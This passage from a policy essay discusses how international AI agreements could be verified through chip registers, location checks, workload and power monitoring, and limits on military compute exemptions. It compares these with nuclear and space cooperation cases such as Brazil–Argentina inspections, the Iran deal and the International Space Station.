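Chips are the natural thing to count because they are expensive physical objects that cannot be copied the way a trained model can. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reports that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory, follow it to a data centre and later confirm that it was still there.

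The sampling formula also works for chips. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and someone has removed 1,000, inspectors who check about 300 serial numbers at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. They would also need cameras or guarded exits, because a company could otherwise move the same chips from one data centre to the next ahead of each inspection.

Chips already sold are a harder problem, because there are millions of them and nobody kept a central register. Scher and Thiergart suggest finding them through company declarations, inspections and intelligence work. They warn that this may be difficult at first, but think governments could locate a significant fraction of them with strong political support.

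A chip could also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem nearer. But if the owner extracts the secret digital key that identifies the chip, another device can answer in its place.

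The United States might try these methods first on chips it exports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends video inspections of data centres and location checks based on signal delays, partly as a trial for later AI agreements. Export controls are a good place to start because the seller can set conditions before delivery. They test an agreement between equals less fully, since the American armed forces would not ask a foreign supplier for permission to move their own chips.

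### Checking what the chips have done

Counting chips shows how much work a country could do, but not what it did. A training run that breaks an agreement uses the same basic arithmetic as a permitted one. Inspectors therefore need a second kind of account, for operations:

unexplained operations = operations the chips could have done − operations inspectors have confirmed

Honest accounts of computing use will not balance exactly, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run that officially needs 10^25 operations may use 1.5 × 10^25. A company could claim that it had repeated calculations when it had trained something else.

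Inspectors can check a declared job by repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, together with the data and code. Inspectors then rerun some intervals, chosen at random, and see whether the results nearly match. As with the plutonium containers, if a developer had faked 80 of 1,000 intervals, inspectors who repeated 37 would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. But repeated runs rarely match exactly, so inspectors have to allow small numerical differences, and a cheat can try to hide a forgery within them.

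The inspected country would also have to load its most valuable files onto the computer that repeats the work. Baker and colleagues propose a jointly guarded computer room, which would serve the same purpose as an information barrier. The inspectors would supply and guard the computers so that they could trust the result, while the inspected country would control everything that left the room so that only a short answer could get out.

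Another method is to limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange corrections to it. A full set of corrections can be as large as the model itself, or about 140 gigabytes for a model the size of the one at the PLA hospital, while a written answer to a user takes a few thousand bytes. Inspectors could therefore let groups of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside, so that each group could answer questions but not join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this is among the most promising methods if governments need one soon, because inspectors can check cables and network equipment without reading any code. Training methods that need less communication could make the limit useless.

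Inspectors could also measure the electricity that chips use. Training and answering questions tend to produce different patterns of use, but a government could disguise training by running it less efficiently, and one determined to cheat would readily accept a 20 per cent loss of speed. Inspectors could make this harder by reading the code once, recording the chips' normal pattern, and investigating when it changes.

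A test from November 2026 uses the same idea. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current feeding an Nvidia H200 chip. The related recordings cover training, answering requests and work unrelated to AI, including training that the testers hid inside a declared job of answering requests. This is the right kind of test because inspectors have to catch deliberate cheating, but one chip on a test bench is far simpler than a data centre with tens of thousands of them.

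*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another method, in which inspectors capture all traffic entering or leaving a data centre and store only a short digital fingerprint of it, along with the time. If they later ask about a particular day, the operator has to show that its declared work produces traffic with the same fingerprint. Any change to the data would change the fingerprint. Inspectors would have to check separately whether the declared work was allowed.

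Scher and Thiergart estimated how feasible each method was and how much development it would still need. Their estimates date from November 2024 and assume that governments strongly support the work.

| Method | What it can show | Feasibility and development time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and counts on site | Where the declared chips are | High, under 1 year |
| Jointly watched exits | Whether chips have left | High, under 2 years |
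| Limits on connections between groups of chips | Whether they could join a large training run | High, under 1 year |
| Patterns in power use and network traffic | Whether the work has changed since inspectors read the code | High, under 2 years |
| Location from signal delays | Roughly where a chip is | High, 2–4 years |
| Adding up confirmed operations | Whether enough are left over for a forbidden run | Medium, under 1 year |
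| Repeating parts of a job | Whether the declared work took place | Medium, 1–5 years |
| Secure processor attached to each chip | What the chip is doing | Medium, 2–5 years |

More recent work supports the general order. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as deployable now, although inspectors cannot be everywhere all the time. It also cites an earlier judgement that the strictest audits, which combine surprise visits, hardware tests and constant monitoring, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

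Security features inside the chips could eventually reveal the most, because they can record the code and data directly, but they are also the hardest to trust. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security device, and in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in related Intel and AMD technologies. China would have particular reason to doubt a monitoring feature designed in California, and the United States would doubt one from Huawei. If engineers found a flaw they could not repair, replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

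### What people could reveal

Three of the six approaches in Baker and colleagues rely on people: rewards and protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. These approaches need little new technology, so governments could start them soonest. A secret project would also have to involve many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models. Neither list is likely to include everyone who built or maintained the data centres.

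Spying can help when the military side is closed because it does not require the other government's permission. A spy or an intercepted message may reveal a military project that no inspector could visit. Interviews and whistleblower programmes are much less likely to work on the military side. An army can choose a small, loyal team and threaten to bring treason charges against anyone who talks. Russia brought such a charge against Alexander Nikitin over his disclosures about naval waste. If AI writes more of its own code, fewer people may also know about a project.

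An intelligence report is also harder to use than an inspection result. The government that obtained it may not want to reveal the source, and the accused government can call it a fabrication. The American accusation about Russian biological weapons has this problem. Intelligence can help a government decide whether to stay in an agreement, but it is less useful for convincing others of a violation.

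### How large could a military exemption be?

An AI agreement could leave military data centres closed and limit only civilian ones. Whether the limit would still mean anything depends on how many chips the military has. Take a forbidden training run of 10^26 operations, the size above which California's 2025 law counts a system as a frontier model. Assume that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice:

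days needed = operations ÷ (chips × operations per second × 86,400)

The run takes about 289 days with 10,000 chips and about 29 days with 100,000. If the exemption has no size limit, a government can use a military site to complete in a month a run that it has promised its companies will not do.

The agreement would have to limit the military to about 7,900 chips to rule out such a run within one year, and to just under 4,000 to rule it out within two. The limit would have to cover all military sites combined, because developers are learning to train one model across several data centres. If the rule instead allowed 10,000 chips at each site, ten sites could train one model on 100,000 chips.

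Chips that the military rents from commercial data centres must count too. If inspectors at a civilian data centre had to ignore every job from a military customer, the exemption would grow with each new military contract.

Inspectors might be able to check the limit without entering a military site, by finding out how many chips are left after they count the civilian ones:

most chips the military could have = chips made or imported − chips counted at civilian sites − chips confirmed destroyed

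Suppose a country has received 1 million chips and inspectors find 992,000 of them at civilian sites. The military then has at most 8,000. The military does not have to say where they are or what they do, so it reveals much less than it would in an inspection. Some armed forces would still object, because a rival would learn roughly how much computing power they had.

The result depends on how accurate the register is. If inspectors lose track of 2 per cent of the million chips, the military could have an extra 20,000, which could finish the forbidden run in about 145 days. Chips are easier to count than plutonium dissolved in acid, since each is a separate object with a serial number. But a small percentage error in a large civilian total can still be bigger than the whole military exemption.

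Smuggling causes the same problem. A military allowed 7,900 chips that secretly obtains another 7,900 can finish the run in six months instead of a year, and inspectors would see no change at the civilian sites they visit. A secret chip factory would weaken the limit even more, but it would be hard to build because it needs machines that only a few companies can make. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably prevent one for years by tracking those machines.

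Inspectors might notice a very large secret site from outside. Scher and Thiergart think searches could work for hidden data centres with more than 50,000 chips, which need a great deal of electricity and cooling. Satellite pictures are much less useful for finding 5,000 chips in an ordinary building, and they do not show whether a data centre runs AI or stores tax records.

Better training methods weaken the limit even if the chip count is exact. If developers can train an equally capable model with half the operations, 10,000 chips need 145 days instead of 289. Two more halvings would cut that to 36 days. Faster chips have the same effect, so an agreement would have to count processing power as well as the number of chips.

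A stricter agreement would leave much less room for exemptions. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations and requiring approval for those above 10^22. At the same speed per chip, 10,000 exempt chips could reach 10^24 operations in about three days, and 100 could reach it in 289. The 2025 draft would also forbid keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s could reach 10^22 operations in 18 days but would need almost five years to reach 10^24.

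Baker and colleagues doubt that governments could enforce any fixed limit on computing or AI abilities indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most advanced projects and give governments time to prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. A military exemption would have to shrink as training methods improved. If the operations needed to train a dangerous model halved every year, an armed force that began with 8,000 exempt chips could keep only 1,000 exempt after three years, and would have to give up the rest or open them to inspection.

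## What makes a civil-military split last or fail?

Inspections are useful only while both governments allow them. Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's nuclear plants since the early 1990s, and American and Russian crews continued to share a space station after Russia invaded Ukraine. Iran accepted unusually close inspection in 2015 but now keeps inspectors out of its most important sites.

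### Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

In the 1970s Brazil and Argentina were rivals under military governments, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Argentina secretly built a uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia and announced it in 1983. In Brazil the navy, army and air force ran a secret "parallel programme" alongside the official civilian one. Estado de Minas' *Por que o Brasil não possui armas nucleares* (2026) describes their work on enrichment and explosives, and a deep shaft in the Cachimbo hills that could have been used for an underground nuclear test.

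Civilian presidents took office in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and began by showing each other their most sensitive nuclear plants. Raúl Alfonsín took José Sarney to Pilcaniyeu in July 1987. Two months later, Sarney told Alfonsín that Brazil could enrich uranium too, before announcing it publicly, and in 1988 Alfonsín visited the Brazilian navy's enrichment centre at Aramar. Sarney's successor closed the Cachimbo shaft in 1990. In July 1991 the two governments promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

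ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones, so each country relies on people who know the technology well and have a strong reason to notice cheating. Outsiders might still worry that two friendly neighbours would overlook each other's faults, so the IAEA also inspects and reaches its own conclusions. It does this under an agreement with both countries and ABACC that was signed in December 1991 and took effect on 4 March 1994 (IAEA, 2026).

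Brazil's safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use, whoever runs the plant. This brought the navy's enrichment at Aramar under inspection, whereas India could leave a facility off its civilian list merely because it stood in a military complex. The navy still protects its centrifuge designs. A civilian fuel factory at Resende also uses its centrifuges, which Brazil put behind panels. After a dispute in 2004, inspectors accepted seeing only the pipes and valves around them. ABACC (2025) reports that the navy's technology centre helped with a course at Resende and in Rio de Janeiro in December 2025 for 12 inspectors, six from each agency.

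Brazil could accept inspections more easily than India because it had given up pursuing nuclear weapons. Its navy had commercial and technical secrets to protect from inspectors, but it had no warheads to hide.

### Submarine fuel reopens the question

Brazil's navy developed enrichment mainly because it wanted a nuclear-powered submarine. Article 13 of the four-party agreement lets Brazil use inspected uranium to fuel a submarine, or a prototype reactor on land, under "special procedures" that it negotiates with the IAEA. Brazil must declare that, while those procedures apply, the fuel will not go into weapons.

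A submarine carries its reactor out of inspectors' reach for months. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in April 2026 that the agency needed a technical way to confirm that the fuel on board at departure was still there and unchanged when the submarine returned (Financial News, 2026). Seals on the reactor could help. But the navy also considers the fuel's design secret, so inspectors may have to confirm how much uranium the fuel contains without learning how the navy made it.

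The talks between Brazil and the IAEA have been slow. According to the IAEA (2024), Brazil announced in December 2021 that it wanted to negotiate and sent a proposal the following May. IAEA staff visited the relevant facilities that autumn and responded with their own proposal. The talks then focused on the land-based prototype, and in September 2024 inspectors tested a way to check its construction without exposing secrets. Speaking for Japan, Shimizu (2025) said in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* that the talks had "accelerated". In April 2026 Grossi still described Brazil as going through the process, and neither side has announced a final arrangement.

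They have time, because the submarine is now due in 2038, 13 years late, although the prototype will need its fuel sooner. Petrov (2026), in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*, reports that the navy says it needs another $194 million a year.

Other countries are watching because Brazil's terms could become a model. Australia and South Korea also plan nuclear submarines, and governments disagree about who should approve the arrangements. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that in November 2026 China wanted the IAEA's board and all its member states to decide how to monitor South Korea's fuel, while the United States said the agency had the authority to negotiate. Australia agrees that a finished arrangement should go to the board but opposes "parallel processes", according to the Australian Permanent Mission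 in Vienna's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*.

A critic writing for InDepthNews argues that exempting naval fuel creates a two-tier inspection system. The objection has some force in Brazil's case because the country has not adopted the Additional Protocol (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor), so the IAEA has weaker means of looking for undeclared material. In September 2025 Brazil's energy minister said the country might one day need nuclear weapons, according to Army Recognition's *Brazilian minister does not rule out developing nuclear weapons* (2025). He presented this as a long-term debate, and Brazil's constitution permits only peaceful nuclear activities. But the remark explains why other governments want the procedures to work even if a future Brazilian government decides to seek nuclear weapons.

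### What Iran and its partners agreed in 2015

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent, a level suited to power stations, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol.

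A lesser-known part of the deal offered Iran help with civilian technology. The partners were prepared to help it set up a nuclear safety centre, train its regulators and improve the safety of its reactors. The European Union began projects with the Iranian regulator, including preparations for a stress test of the Bushehr power station. Iran's neighbours across the Gulf also had an interest in the results, since the test assesses how a plant would cope with an extreme earthquake or a long power cut.

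The partners also planned to convert Fordow, an enrichment plant that Iran had built inside a mountain near Qom. Iran promised to stop enriching uranium there for 15 years and turn the site into a research centre. Russia would help adapt some of the site's centrifuges to produce stable isotopes, which are non-radioactive forms of an element that hospitals and industry use. Centrifuges separate heavier atoms from lighter ones in a spinning gas, and they work on elements other than uranium. The conversion gave Iranian engineers civilian work and would have brought foreign scientists into the building. But Iran kept 1,044 centrifuges at Fordow, so it could return to enriching uranium fairly quickly.

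### The dispute over Parchin

Parchin is a military complex south-east of Tehran. The IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon in a building there, and in early 2012 it asked to see the building. Iran refused and carried out extensive work at the site, which the agency followed in satellite pictures.

In September 2015 Iran and the IAEA agreed on a compromise for inspecting a building at Parchin. Iranian technicians swabbed surfaces for dust while the IAEA watched by camera. The agency's head then visited the building and found it empty, with signs of recent renovation. Laboratory analysis found two particles of chemically processed uranium, too few to show what had happened there. That December the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort on nuclear weapons before the end of 2003, and that later work at Parchin had seriously damaged the agency's ability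 to check the site.

The 2015 deal set a timetable for future disputes of this kind:

1. The IAEA would explain its suspicion and ask for access, and it had 14 days to reach an agreement with Iran.
2. If they failed, a commission of the eight parties had seven days to decide what Iran should do, by consensus or with at least five votes.
3. Iran then had three days to comply.

The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union together had five votes, enough to approve access even if Russia and China sided with Iran. Critics said that 24 days was long enough to clean a building. Supporters replied that traces of uranium are very hard to remove, and the particles found at Parchin lend some support to this. The critics had a stronger case about explosive tests without nuclear material, which can leave little evidence. The procedure seems never to have been completed, so nobody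 knows whether Iran would have opened a military site in time.

### From the American withdrawal to the strikes

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year, then exceeded them in stages. When Iran put uranium back into the centrifuges at Fordow in November 2019, the United States cancelled the sanctions waiver that let Russia work there. The Russian company suspended the project because it could not make pure isotopes in the same hall as uranium. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and that April it began enriching to 60 per cent.

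On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month. According to a Persian text of the agency's latest report, Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), Iran passed a law suspending cooperation in July and agreed on new inspection procedures with IAEA director general Rafael Grossi in Cairo on 9 September. Iran declared that agreement over on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution against Iran.

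In October, Iran declared the 2015 deal finished. Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026) attributes this mainly to the return of international sanctions. A second war began with American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026, and in September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

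### What inspectors can see in late 2026

The IAEA does not know where Iran's most dangerous uranium is. It last located 440.9 kilograms, enriched to 60 per cent, at the sites that were later bombed. At 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for each weapon, the agency's usual measure:

440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

This agrees with the IAEA's own estimate, reported in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), that the material could yield up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Tabnak rightly points out that the agency's report does not show that Iran has diverted anything, but the agency says it can no longer confirm that no diversion has occurred.

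Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began, but the agency has never inspected the plant and still does not know exactly where it is.

Inspectors returned to Iran for a time. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) told its board that they had visited many of the undamaged facilities. Later press reports probably overlook those visits when they state that inspectors have seen only the Bushehr power station since June 2025. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes the one known inspection in 2026, at Bushehr on 12–15 September. Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent and is the Iranian site that worries other governments least.

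Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens its nuclear sites. Reza Najafi, its ambassador to the IAEA, said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption was blaming the victim, according to the state broadcaster Press TV in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). On 15 November 2026 a deputy foreign minister added that the request for access was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. The suspicion is reasonable, since a report that uranium had survived at a particular site would show the United States where to bomb again, but it also suits a government with something to hide. Managed access could conceal the damage to the buildings, but inspectors would still have to report how much uranium was left.

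Iran now says it needs its enriched uranium, including the 60 per cent stock, for nuclear-powered ships and submarines. Like Brazil, it could ask to take naval fuel out of normal inspection. The terms the IAEA accepts from Brazil may therefore limit what it can refuse Iran.

Safety contacts have held up better than inspections. When the strikes began in 2026, the IAEA (2026) opened its emergency centre and put a regional network of radiation monitors on alert, which showed no increase at that point. Iran's neighbours are in danger too. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that a drone had damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates on 17 May, and that the plant had needed backup power from diesel generators. Governments can share radiation readings during a war because the readings don't show where anyone keeps uranium. The larger safety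 programme of 2015, with its training centre and European experts, did not survive.

### Why the space station partnership continued

The American and Russian space agencies have built and run the International Space Station together since 1998. Although Roscosmos, the Russian partner, acts as a civilian institution in this work, it is a state corporation that also oversees companies that make nuclear missiles, including the designers of the Sarmat, Russia's newest heavy intercontinental missile.

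In 2000, Congress barred NASA from paying Russia for work on the International Space Station unless the president certified that Russia was preventing missile and nuclear sales to Iran. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA needed seats on Russian Soyuz spacecraft, so in 2005 Congress allowed the payments without that certification. It later renewed the exception. From 2011 to 2020, the Soyuz was the only way for American astronauts to reach the station.

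The two countries also depend on each other to run the station, and neither could simply separate its part and operate it alone. Solar panels on the American side supply most of the electricity, and American gyroscopes keep the station pointing the right way without using fuel. Russian engines raise its orbit and move it out of the path of debris.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Rogozin, suggested that the International Space Station might fall out of orbit without Russia. American sanctions hit Russia's aerospace industry but still allowed civilian space cooperation. In July 2022, on the day Rogozin lost his job, NASA and Roscosmos agreed to fly Americans on Soyuz and Russians on American spacecraft, which ensures that both countries have someone on board the station even if one type of spacecraft cannot fly. Russia later agreed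 to stay until 2028.

The arrangement soon proved useful. In December 2022 a docked Soyuz lost its coolant, leaving an American and two Russians without a safe way home in an emergency. Engineers gave the American, Frank Rubio, a place in a SpaceX capsule until Russia could send an empty Soyuz.

Europe's joint Mars mission with Roscosmos is a useful comparison because it involved the same Russian agency and the same war. The European Space Agency (ESA) was relying heavily on Russia to launch the ExoMars rover and supply its landing platform, but Russia could do without the rover. ESA suspended the mission in March 2022 and ended the partnership that July.

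The difference fits a simple rule. A partner stays while:

loss from leaving > political cost of staying

Either partner can end the work alone, so both need a strong reason to continue. ESA could stop working with Russia and delay its Mars rover for several years without endangering anyone, but NASA would have put a space station with people on board at risk.

Dependence explains only part of why the partnership has lasted. The partnership requires little access to Russia's closed military sites, such as missile factories, and both governments value the prestige. American dependence has also fallen, because American cargo ships have shown since 2022 that they can raise the station's orbit too.

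### How the cases compare

The table leaves out single requests and transfers, such as China's request for permissive action links.

| Case | Years active | What interrupted it | Who ended or stopped it | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–India reactor safety talks | From 1994 | Indian nuclear tests in 1998 | United States, until 2003 | The talks |
| India's separation plan | From 2006 | Nothing | Nobody | Inspection of 14 power reactors |
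| US safety information for Israel | Still in place | No known break | Nobody | The exchange |
| US help guarding Pakistani weapons | 2001 to at least 2007 | Not public | Not public | Training and equipment, in unknown condition |
| US laboratories and China's weapons academy | Early 1990s to 1999 | Espionage accusations | United States discouraged it, then China broke it off | Unofficial contacts |
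| US laboratories and China's civilian institute | 1984–1999, then from 2005 | The same accusations, later worse relations | China in 1999; later unclear | Training centre, unofficial meetings |
| Chinese launches of US satellites | 1990s | Dispute over rocket advice | US Congress | Some exchange of orbital data |
| French help with the Wuhan laboratory | 2004 to about 2017 | French researchers never arrived | Unclear | The laboratory |
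| Protection of Russian nuclear material | 1993–2014 | First invasion of Ukraine | Both | Equipment, in unknown condition |
| Clean-up at Andreeva Bay | About 2000 to 2022 | Full-scale invasion of Ukraine | Western donors | Cranes and buildings; Russia's own work |
| Arctic Military Environmental Cooperation | 1996 to late 2000s | Liability and access disputes | It wound down | Fuel containers, radiation monitors |
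| Visits to Russian biological sites | 1991 to mid-1990s | Dispute over military sites | No single side | No further visits |
| Grants to Russian biologists | Early 1990s to 2015 | Russia's decision to leave | Russia | Research and safety training |
| Trilateral Initiative | 1996–2002 | New governments | United States and Russia | Designs for measuring weapons plutonium |
| Brazil and Argentina | From 1991 | Nothing | Nobody | Joint inspections |
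| Iran nuclear deal | 2015–2025 | US withdrawal, then strikes | United States, then Iran | Some inspection at Bushehr |
| International Space Station | From 1998 | Nothing | Nobody | Joint operation |
| US–China AI talks | 2024, then from 2026 | Change of US president | The first talks lapsed | A new dialogue |

### Four possible explanations

Cooperation has not lasted best where civilian and military sites, staff and budgets were most cleanly separated. India's nuclear department runs both power stations and the weapons programme, Brazil's navy enriches uranium, and Roscosmos oversees missile makers, yet all three arrangements continue. The talks on AI also resumed in 2026 despite China's policy of military-civil fusion. Andreeva Bay, by contrast, had a civilian owner and no military task, but its foreign donors still left. China's civilian institute was separate from the weapons academy,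 but lost its American partners in the same scandal. Separation helps partners decide what they can safely share, but it seems to give cooperation little protection once a government wants to stop.

**Mutual dependence** may help a split last. The space station supports this explanation, and ExoMars shows that cooperation can fail when only one partner depends on the other. But the American and Indian regulators resumed their talks after a break of almost five years, though neither needs the other to run its reactors. The United States also sends safety information to Israel without depending on anything in return. These exchanges take few resources, so a government may see no reason to end them. The satellite trade is harder for the theory to explain, because Congress stopped it even though American companies wanted cheap launches and China wanted their money. Commercial losses may be too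 small to outweigh a security scandal, or may fall on people with too little influence.

**Domestic politics in the partner state.** American politics explains many of the breaks. Congress restricted the satellite launches and drove the halt in the Indian safety talks, a congressional report helped end the laboratory work with China, and a new president left the Iran deal. Yet ABACC has outlasted presidents of very different parties in Argentina and Brazil, and India's bargain has survived every change of American government since 2008. Domestic politics does not explain why the Western donors left Andreeva Bay in 2022, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine would have put almost any government under the same pressure. The explanation is also hard to disprove, because someone can trace nearly any government decision to politics at home.

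Cooperation tends to follow the wider relationship between the two states. Cooperation with Russia shrank after each invasion of Ukraine, and India's bargain grew out of better relations with Washington. The space station is the clearest exception, since cooperation with Russia continued there. The United States and Iran reached their nuclear deal in 2015 despite having had no diplomatic relations for 35 years. China and the United States have exchanged orbital data and opened talks on AI while competing bitterly over chips.

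Cooperation can also improve relations between states. Hecker cites research by the historian Pete Millwood, who argues that exchanges between scientists helped the United States and China establish formal relations in 1979. The visits by Sarney and Alfonsín may have had a similar effect in South America, because each plant they showed each other made the next step easier to defend at home.

Eighteen cases are too few to show which of the four explanations is right. If each explanation is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, or about one case for each. The cases are also a poor sample. Most involve the United States, several share the same partner or the same crisis, and Brazil, Iran and the space station were included because their outcomes differ. Historians rarely study secret or very dull arrangements, so there may be many uncounted successes and failures.

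Luck could also produce some of the pattern. If every arrangement had the same 5 per cent chance of ending in any year, the chance of lasting 30 years would be 0.95^30, or about 21 per cent, and roughly four of 18 arrangements would last that long. Someone looking for a reason those four survived would probably find one, even though only chance separated them from the rest.

The events of 2022 come closest to a fair test, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine strained several arrangements with Russia at once. Cooperation on the space station continued, while ExoMars and the Western work at Andreeva Bay stopped. Mutual dependence is therefore a somewhat more convincing explanation for that year than the others. But Norway, which is close to Andreeva Bay, also had a strong interest in removing the spent nuclear fuel there, and it still suspended its cooperation.
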